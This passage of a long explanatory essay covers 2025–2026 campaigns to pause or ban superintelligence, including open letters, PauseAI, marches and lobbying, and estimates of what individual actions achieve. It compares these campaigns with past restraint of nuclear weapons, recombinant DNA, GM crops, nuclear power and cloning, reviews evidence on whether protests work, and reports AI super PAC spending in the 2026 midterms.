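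Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed the 2025 statement when it launched, although each had signed one of the 2023 texts. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, but by signing, Altman and Musk would have been calling for a ban on something their own companies were trying to build. Mowshowitz signed the 2025 statement after declining to sign the pause letter. He now thinks the letter did harm, because critics still use it to mock anyone who worries about future AI.

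### How a letter can work without changing anyone's mind

The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that people who worry in private learn they are not alone. A member of Congress may fear superintelligence and suspect that several colleagues do too, yet keep quiet because she isn't sure they would back her.

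In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes compare the problem to choosing a restaurant for a date. A packed, unremarkable place is a safer choice than an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because nobody blames the person who followed the crowd if the meal is bad.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much silence this can produce. His argument can be applied to a legislature where all hundred members privately want a ban. One will speak up alone, a second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, until all hundred have spoken. But if the second legislator also waits for two colleagues, the first one speaks and nobody follows. All hundred privately want the ban in both cases, but an observer would see a hundred supporters in the first and only one in the second.

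An open letter avoids this problem because its organisers collect signatures privately and publish them all at once. If ten of the hundred legislators sign, everyone who was waiting for ten or fewer colleagues can speak, and the rest follow.

People misjudge what others think. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess of that support was between 37% and 43%. A similar gap may exist for superintelligence. But legislators look to particular people, and a Republican senator probably learns more from Bannon's signature than from the signatures of 134,000 strangers. Signing also takes little effort, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone would give up for the cause.

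### Signing a goal without a plan

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the 2025 statement counterproductive. He argued that any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign", because only a global body with enormous power could enforce it. Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

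Ball also had a narrower objection, which is harder to answer. He didn't see how existing research could continue if superintelligence were prohibited "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had signed and thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

The statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. If nearly every expert had to agree, a few holdouts could prolong the ban for decades. If a regulator decided, the prohibition would work more like a licensing system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reads it similarly, saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The signatories can therefore agree on the text while wanting quite different laws.

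### What the campaigns of 2026 want

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a binding international treaty that pauses the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Da Rui and Fournes, who help run it, report groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 volunteer applications a month. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years. In June 2026 it expected its money to run out in October, but Fournes later reported a donation that should fund it for another two months.

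Stop the AI Race asks company heads to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan, who marched with the group in July, says he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD" but admired this demand (Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The promise requires nothing of a company until all its rivals have made it, so it is a good test of executives who say they race only because others do. But if one company refuses, the others are free to continue, and nobody can yet properly check whether a rival has paused.

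PauseAI made a similar demand of three chief executives in February and counted Hassabis as already supportive, because he had told an interviewer that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. In September, according to *Michaël Trazzi's quick takes*, Stop the AI Race instead wanted San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Even if city officials had that power, companies could do the work elsewhere.

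The national walkout of 20 October had the broadest alliance and a looser demand, to "freeze AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable tells job-seekers that preventing superintelligence is one of its aims, but one sign outside OpenAI's office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

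In March, the Future of Life Institute publicised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. The groups want AI that amplifies human abilities, and they oppose using it to replace people and concentrate power. In February, the institute also announced a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for state and federal AI safety rules, with a budget larger than PauseAI's total spending up to then.

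Humans in Control is looking further ahead, to the 2028 presidential primaries. It recruits volunteers in states that vote early to question candidates who are still forming their views on AI. It hopes the next president will act in early 2029. AI research could already be fully automated by then on Kokotajlo's forecast, whereas Greenblatt's would leave a year or two before that happens.

### Campaigns aimed at members of parliament

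Some campaigners go directly to legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's British group has also concentrated on Parliament, and its director gives unusually candid figures (Miller (2026), *One year of PauseAI UK*).

In August 2025, 63 politicians signed the group's letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. That December, the group helped organise a parliamentary debate and sent every MP a memo. Miller believes three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed. A film screening in Parliament drew only two MPs, one lord and four or five staff.

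Da Rui and Fournes think briefings alone will not be enough. They describe a Belgian member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. On this view, politicians need support from constituents before they can safely use the arguments experts give them.

### Allies with other reasons for marching

About half of the people who join PauseAI's Australian group care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, according to one of its founders. Alexander described the San Francisco march in July as half safety campaigners and half people from groups that oppose data centres. PauseAI organised February's march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on AI's present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found illustrators there who were worried about stolen work,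 and many people who were worried about water.

Campaigners disagree about whether to build such a coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for AI safety advocates to get what they want. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* advises against trying, and attributes the attempt partly to a feeling that lobbying elites has achieved all it can. PauseAI marches with other groups but tries to stay focused on its one demand, which it keeps in its name, and it can withdraw the brand from a chapter that strays.

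PauseAI has publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, a separate organisation that had been a close ally, partly because PauseAI objects to attacks on the character of people who build AI. PauseAI US also wants a treaty, though it expects to do most good by making milder measures more acceptable. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a commenter claimed that one large funder of AI safety work had blocked all grants for advocacy, which would help explain PauseAI's thin budget.

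### How many people turned up

Counts of protesters are rough, and organisers have a reason to round up. Local reports on several of the American events include Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026), Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) and, on the student walkouts, News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

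| Date in 2026 | Event | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | March in London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
| 21 March | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | Dozens | Campbell |
| 11 July | Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | About 200 expected beforehand | Trazzi |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
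| 20 October | Walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 20 October | Walkout, State University of New York at Purchase | Dozens | News 12 |

The October walkout took place across 50 cities and campuses. If two dozen people had walked out in each, the total would have been 1,200, about the number of AI company employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the day after its launch.

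The London march was much larger than PauseAI's protest there the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people. In Miller's most hopeful scenario, protests double in size every seven months, though he cautions against taking the figure literally. At that rate, a march of 300 would take nearly seven years to reach a million, which is later than most of the dates the marchers worry about. Miller expects an AI disaster to draw large crowds sooner, but the Hugging Face incident had not done so by October.

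### Why so few worried people protest

Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) tells the story of Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign for PauseAI in Germany. He used to have three reasons for doing nothing. He thought that superintelligence was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. Recent events have weakened the first two reasons for many people, but the third is still tempting for everyone, because a marcher gives up a Saturday while those who stay at home benefit equally from a safer world.

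Low turnout is normal even for popular causes. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) studied a Dutch community before and after a huge peace demonstration in 1983. About three-quarters of the people they surveyed sympathised with the movement, but only around 4% went. More than half of those who had meant to go did not.

Friends make a large difference to whether people join a protest. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly because they had stronger ties to other participants and more experience of organising. Most people worried about superintelligence don't know anyone who protests about it, so they rarely receive a personal invitation.

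Fatalism probably keeps others from protesting. Someone who believes that nothing can stop AI has no reason to march, and when most people think this way, the low turnout seems to confirm their belief.

### Books, films and online video

Awareness campaigns reach far more people than marches do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the *New York Times* bestseller list in September 2025. A video about *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has several million views on YouTube. *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which a father-to-be questions the heads of AI companies, premiered at Sundance in January 2026.

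Audience figures count every viewer alike, but some viewers matter much more than others. Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and one such reader may be worth a great many anonymous views. (His government still opposes a slowdown, so even the right reader may not be enough.)

Miller has decided to leave mass communication to others. He expects AI progress to alarm the public by itself, and he wants his group to be the first thing alarmed people find. This makes sense if the effect of a single message fades within weeks, as it did for the political advertisements in Texas, because a group can keep people involved after their alarm has passed.

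### Writing to a representative

Congressional staff typically log each message by subject and position, send a standard reply, and show the member the totals and perhaps a few striking letters. They give little weight to mail from outside the district. British MPs, by convention, deal only with their own constituents.

Contacting a congressional office tends to have more influence when it takes more effort. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation (2011), a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, 97% of staff said that a visit from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided member. The figure was 88% for individually written emails and about half for identical form emails. PauseAI's emailing tool lets a supporter send a personalised message in under a minute, which increases the number of messages but is less likely to produce a letter that anyone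 shows to the member.

Staff may flatter the public when they answer such surveys, so experiments are better evidence. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Congress is harder to persuade, especially on subjects that rich companies lobby about.

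A useful letter includes the writer's address, the name of one bill and a request the member can act on, such as co-sponsoring that bill. The current Congress is about to end, so a request to co-sponsor will be more useful once sponsors have reintroduced their bills in the next one. Opponents of a slowdown can write too, and the office will log their letters the same way.

### What one letter might be worth

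A rough calculation shows what someone has to believe for a letter to be worth an hour of their time. If 30 individual letters to an undecided member of Congress have a tenth of the effect that Bergan and Cole found, they would raise the chance of support by 1.2 percentage points. That is 0.04 points per letter, or 1 in 2,500. The next two steps are guesses.

| Step | First guess | Each guess ten times lower |
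|---|---|---|
| The letter wins the member's support | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| That support decides whether the bill becomes law | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The law prevents human extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People alive | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Expected lives saved by one letter | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

For comparison, someone who earned $25 in that hour and gave it to a charity that saves a life for about $5,000 would save 0.005 lives on average. The letter is more than 600 times better on the first set of guesses and somewhat worse on the second, and nobody has evidence that would rule out either set.

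The calculation also assumes that the law helps. The law could instead raise the risk by giving the lead to a more careless developer, in which case the same letter would lead to more deaths. A writer who thinks the law is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm should cut the 3.2 to 0.064. Working out which bill deserves support may therefore be a better use of the first hour than writing a letter.

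Multiplying guesses can also mislead, as an exchange under Miller's article shows. A commenter estimated the chance that a march of a million people would push the British prime minister into seeking a global pause. He put the chance of continued growth in protests at 50%, a frightening AI incident at 10% and a government response at 10%, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller replied that the chance of an incident was closer to 30%, and that an incident would itself make a response fairly likely. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the estimate rises to 7.5%, fifteen times the commenter's figure.

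### Voting, giving, joining and changing jobs

A single vote almost never decides a national election. Andrew Gelman and colleagues put the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. Voters have more influence if they tell candidates what their votes depend on, for example at a public meeting. Primaries are a good time to do this, because fewer people vote in them and candidates have made fewer promises.

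Donations matter most to groups that can't easily find other money. PauseAI says it needs $300,000 a year to survive, about $820 a day, and around $1 million to grow as planned. A small gift makes a visible difference to a budget that size, but donors have reason to ask whether larger funders have good reasons for staying away. American donors can generally deduct gifts to a charity from their taxes, but not gifts to the kind of organisation that does most of the work with candidates. Humans in Control has one organisation of each kind. It accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses it from their founders and top executives.

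Joining a group may be the most underrated option. Miller has about 20 volunteers who each spend more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when he asks. One more person giving an evening a month would enlarge the first group by 5%. The founder of PauseAI's Australian group is a maths teacher who began contacting politicians in early 2025 with no connections, and now sometimes gets to meet them.

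Changing jobs can have the most effect of anything one person does, but it also requires the most sacrifice. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Few people's resignations would make the news, but others could move into AI policy, safety research or organising. Their effect there would depend on how much better they were at the job than whoever would otherwise have it.

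Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she told Huck in *The people fighting back against an AI future*. If Erdil is right that full automation is more likely to come around 2040, she will have many years in which the degree could be useful. Because she has only paused her studies, she may still be able to finish it.

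## What did public pressure achieve against earlier dangerous technologies?

Public pressure has helped to restrain several frightening technologies since the 1970s. Campaigners seldom got exactly what they asked for, though, and they usually had help from an accident, a sceptical legislature or customers who could easily do without the product. The best-known cases are famous partly because they led to change, so they probably make restraint look easier than it is.

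### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups, several of which wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. She advised them to win over the public by asking the Soviet Union to stop too. Her written proposal, published the next April, called on both countries to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

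The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and that polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against. In autumn 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. About 18 million Americans voted on it that year, 60% of them in favour, according to Outrider's *Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

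Congress and the presidency were harder to win. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was non-binding and full of contradictory amendments. Cortright (2022), in a review of Henry Maar's history of the movement, *Freeze!*, concludes that the resolution did nothing to restrain the nuclear build-up. The Senate defeated a similar resolution. In 1984 Ronald Reagan beat Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, in 49 of the 50 states. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

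The White House still took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and told each to make at least four public appearances against the freeze within thirty days. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles he wanted. In December 1987 he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

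Historians disagree about how much of this the protesters caused. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* gives them most of the credit, partly based on interviews with Reagan's officials. One of them, McFarlane, told Wittner that Congress would not have funded new weapons without "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Soviet records provide better evidence. According to notes of a Politburo meeting in February 1987, Gorbachev called his offer to negotiate separately on these missiles a "response to the state of public opinion around the world". He was talking privately to colleagues, so he had little reason to flatter protesters.

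Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks Freeman exaggerates the activists' influence. Reagan ignored the call for a freeze and put hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, which he then traded away for the Soviet ones. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given him nothing similar to trade. That is a strong argument against the freeze as a policy, but it doesn't explain why Reagan negotiated as he did. Griffith says Reagan never wavered from the "zero option" of removing all these missiles, but Wittner reports that Reagan shelved it in March 1983, when allied governments were under pressure from their own protesters, and offered equal numbers instead.

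Reagan himself linked the zero option to the demonstrations in Western Europe. He announced it seven months before the New York rally, so European marchers probably deserve more credit for it than American ones. The protests on both continents seem to have made him negotiate sooner and more flexibly than he otherwise would have, but the treaty also needed Gorbachev, who came to power only in March 1985. (Cortright, who agrees with Wittner, led the peace group SANE in those years and has some stake in the answer.)

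### Scientists who stopped their own work

The scientists who developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, restrained themselves before most of the public had heard of it. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria, in case a modified microbe escaped and spread disease. Researchers apparently complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and not to do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

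The pause lasted only seven months, and conditions for it were unusually good. The field was small, nobody yet had a product to sell, and a laboratory that broke the later guidelines could lose its grant.

The wider public got involved after the scientists had made their rules. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments. A panel of residents questioned scientists for months and recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions, and the city allowed this in February 1977. Congress considered several bills that year but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the Asilomar meeting had helped scientists keep control of the issue, because it dealt with laboratory safety and left out matters such as biological weapons. The epidemic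 that people had feared did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years.

Scientists have much less power over a project that a government wants. In October 1949 a committee of leading physicists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on the bomb three months later, and the United States tested one in November 1952.

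### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The first large shipments of genetically modified soya reached Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef, so the public had little trust in official assurances about food. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups asked shops to refuse modified food and governments to stop approving it.

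Opponents of genetically modified food in Europe largely succeeded within about three years. The British frozen-food chain Iceland dropped modified ingredients from its own brand in 1998, and most large British supermarkets had followed by the end of 1999. From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union approved no new modified crop or food. This moratorium needed no new law, because modified crops already required approval and enough governments refused to give it. Since 2015, EU members have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and most do.

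Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), give the activists much of the credit, but they also stress the structure of the food industry. The new crops helped farmers but offered shoppers no benefit they could notice. A supermarket therefore lost little by dropping them, and it risked losing customers if a rival dropped them first. Competition spread restraint among supermarkets, whereas it pushes AI companies to go faster.

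The campaign didn't stop farmers in North and South America from planting modified crops on a vast scale, and Europe still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya a year for animal feed. The fear of eating modified crops was probably mistaken, so public pressure can evidently succeed whether or not the danger is real. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no sound evidence that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

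### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power wanted governments to stop licensing reactors and close existing ones. At first sight, they seem to have won in the United States. Police arrested 1,414 protesters at the site of a planned plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire, in May 1977. The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 set off a larger wave of protest. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered almost none for decades afterwards.

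The timing suggests that protests were not the main cause of the collapse in American reactor orders. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and building costs were rising. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) shows that protests against nuclear power were rare in the early 1970s and took off only after 1975, so they can't have started the collapse. They may have helped to complete it, since every delay in building a plant added interest to its cost. The Three Mile Island accident also led regulators to tighten their rules. The main owner of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, a famous target of protests, went bankrupt in 1988, but one of the plant's two reactors opened in 1990. The other famous target, the Diablo Canyon plant in California, also opened.

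In Europe the results varied by country. Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% in 1978 not to switch on a nuclear plant the country had already built. France kept building reactors. In Germany, protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl in February 1975, the Green party took up their cause in parliament and later in government, and a 2002 law set out a gradual phase-out. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

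Germany burned more coal because it closed nuclear reactors early. In a 2019 working paper, the economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Whether giving up a technology makes people safer depends partly on what they use instead.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Governments restricted human cloning without pressure from a mass movement. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed a protocol banning human cloning. Bioethicists, churches and many scientists pressed for such rules and met little resistance. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans said human cloning was morally wrong.

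Countries could not agree on whether to allow cloning embryos for research, so the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration on human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. Even so, nobody is known to have cloned one. Demand was small because most infertile couples had other options, and the risk to the child was obvious, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

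Changing an embryo's genes in ways its descendants inherit is a harder test, because parents might want it to prevent disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it to twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. Grace regards this as a striking example of restraint without a treaty, since any country that went ahead might gain an advantage. The restraint may not last, since in 2025 several American start-ups said they would work on editing embryos.

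Historians can hardly credit public protest here, because there was so little of it. The important factor was that nearly everyone, including most people able to do the work, already thought it was wrong.

### Measuring the effect of protest

It is hard to separate the effect of a protest from the effect of the worries behind it using case histories. Giugni tried to do this statistically. He counted the American protests on environmental, nuclear-power and peace issues that the *New York Times* reported on Sundays and Mondays from 1975 to 1995, and compared each year's total with the change in policy a year later.

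Giugni found that protest on its own had no detectable effect in the direction the protesters wanted. When protests against nuclear power coincided with public opposition to it, nuclear energy's share of electricity tended to do worse the following year, but the link was weak and did not appear for construction permits. Peace protests had no detectable effect on defence spending, though politicians made more statements in favour of peace the year after. Similarly, during the freeze campaign, Reagan changed his language well before his policy. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each test and did not control for other causes, so he could easily have missed a real effect. Total defence spending is also a poor measure of success for a movement that mainly opposed particular weapons.

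Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to test whether protests affect how people vote. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in more than 500 places on 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline. Rain kept some people at home. Among counties with the same likelihood of rain on an April day, it was a matter of chance which ones had rain that day. If the dry counties later voted differently from the rainy ones, their larger rallies were probably the reason.

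Rain on the day of the rally reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 congressional elections by 1.04% of a county's population, and each extra protester added about 12.6 Republican votes. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025), a review of such studies, takes both figures from the paper. In a county of 100,000 people, they imply that rain kept about 83 people away from the rally and reduced the Republican vote by about 1,040. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards.

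Madestam and colleagues think the rallies gained about a dozen votes for each protester because people met there, formed local groups and kept recruiting for the next year and a half. An effect that large seems implausible from an afternoon's protest alone. They also tested whether rain on other April days between 1980 and 2008 predicted the result equally well, and no other date produced as large a cumulative effect.

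Researchers have also used rain to study a much slower effect of demonstrations. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. According to Dickens, people in places where it had rained that day were less supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993, mainly if they had been under 20 at the time. Those places also had more birth defects in the 1980s, possibly because they did less about pollution. A demonstration can apparently influence young people's views for years afterwards, but such a slow effect would be of little use to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

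These successes may not be typical. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to the climate. They compared opinion before and after each wave began, and between places with many protests and places with few. The protests produced a burst of online activity and almost nothing else. The one clear exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd, which increased support for the Democrats and legislative work on racial issues. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, they report that the online attention faded within two weeks. Even the first Women's March, which drew over four million people in January 2017, had no consistent effect on the attitudes they measured.

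The methods sometimes give contradictory results. A weather study of that same march, by Magdalena Larreboure and Felipe González, found that the march won votes for women candidates in 2018. Another weather study found that Black Lives Matter protests helped the Democrats, but Dickens rejects that finding because rain a month before the protests began seemed to affect the vote almost as much as rain during them.

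Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. When Dickens added one hypothetical study showing no effect for each real one, the average effect per protester on vote share fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Dickens is still 90% confident that protests work in some settings, but discloses having donated to PauseAI US and wanting to find that protests work. The weather studies covered only large, nationwide protests in the US, and a march of two dozen people outside an AI company may have no effect.

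### When protesters turn violent

Violence by protesters appears to help their opponents. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, seven months before a presidential election. As he explained to Science News in *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, nobody can assign riots to counties at random, so he too used rainfall as a natural experiment. Dickens reports that violent protest cut the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to ten.

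Wasow also found that counties near nonviolent protests in the 1960s moved towards the Democrats. That result is weaker, because he couldn't use rainfall to test whether the protests caused the shift, and protesters may have chosen places that were already changing. Gethin and Pons studied protests fifty years later with different methods and likewise found that protests generally provoke no backlash unless they become violent.

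Less is known about the effect of property damage that hurts nobody. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists cut down part of a field of genetically modified maize in Norfolk, and the following year a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. British supermarkets kept removing genetically modified food, but this is only one case, and British shoppers had already sided with the activists.

### How AI compares

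The earlier technologies differed in ways that help to explain how quickly, and how far, people restrained them.

| Technology | Who had to stop | Harm people could see | What people could use instead | How others could check | Time to main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | Two governments | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Other weapons | Satellites and inspectors | Over 7 years |
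| Recombinant DNA | A small research field | None | Older methods, for a few months | Funders and colleagues | Immediate pause; guidelines in 2 years |
| Modified food in Europe | Seed companies and shops | None established | Ordinary crops | Laboratory tests of food | 2–3 years |
| German nuclear power | A few utilities | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Coal, gas, renewables | Nobody can hide a power station | 48 years |
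| Human cloning | Fertility clinics and laboratories | Failed animal pregnancies | Other fertility treatment | Difficult before a birth | Under a year |

Restraining AI is easier while few companies can build frontier systems, but their number will grow as training gets cheaper. Nearly all of them are now in two countries, so the situation resembles the missile talks more than cloning, which many laboratories could have attempted. Partial restraint would achieve less for AI than it did for crops. Europeans could keep modified maize out of their fields while Americans grew it, but a superintelligence that escaped control in one country would endanger every country.

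Public pressure seems to depend less on visible harm than one might expect. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and shoppers rejected modified soya without seeing anyone fall ill. In both cases people had something definite to picture and little trust in those who told them not to worry. The Hugging Face break-in was a minor event of this kind for AI, and many people distrust the companies, which on balance slightly favours restraint. Relying on a bigger accident to persuade people would be dangerous. After Three Mile Island, operators still controlled every other reactor in the country, whereas people might not recover from a serious loss of control over AI.

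Commercial value makes a technology much harder to restrain. People gave up modified soya and cloning easily because they had substitutes, and German utilities could replace nuclear power with coal. A company that wants a more capable model than today's has no substitute, and investors have put far more money into AI than anyone put into cloning.

Verification is also a weak point for AI at present. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each other's country for 13 years. The equipment for checking what AI chips are doing isn't ready, and a finished model is easier to hide than a missile because it fits on a portable drive.

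Time may be the greatest difference between superintelligence and these earlier cases. If superintelligence is decades away, a campaign as slow as Germany's might be quick enough. If it is three years away, only the fastest cases are a useful guide, and in those somebody could already refuse permission or money. European governments withheld approval for new crops, Clinton withheld federal funds, and American biologists needed grants from the NIH. The freeze movement had no similar way to stop the whole arms race, but it could press Congress to refuse money for the MX. American frontier companies need neither a federal licence nor federal money, so opponents have to get a new law through Congress before any official can refuse permission.

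## Does public pressure slow AI development, and when does it backfire?

Public pressure has had a clearer effect on where companies can build data centres than on how fast they develop AI. In November 2026, voters in dozens of towns rejected data centres, and voters nationally elected a Congress more likely to regulate frontier AI. Frontier companies slowed some of their work that year, but the reasons they gave had little to do with voters or protesters.

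### What the money bought in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

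The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in June for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for and against Bores, which was over two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have frightened other legislators, but it did not get an opponent of regulation into the seat.

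The networks then mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's main expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with a similar strategy, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

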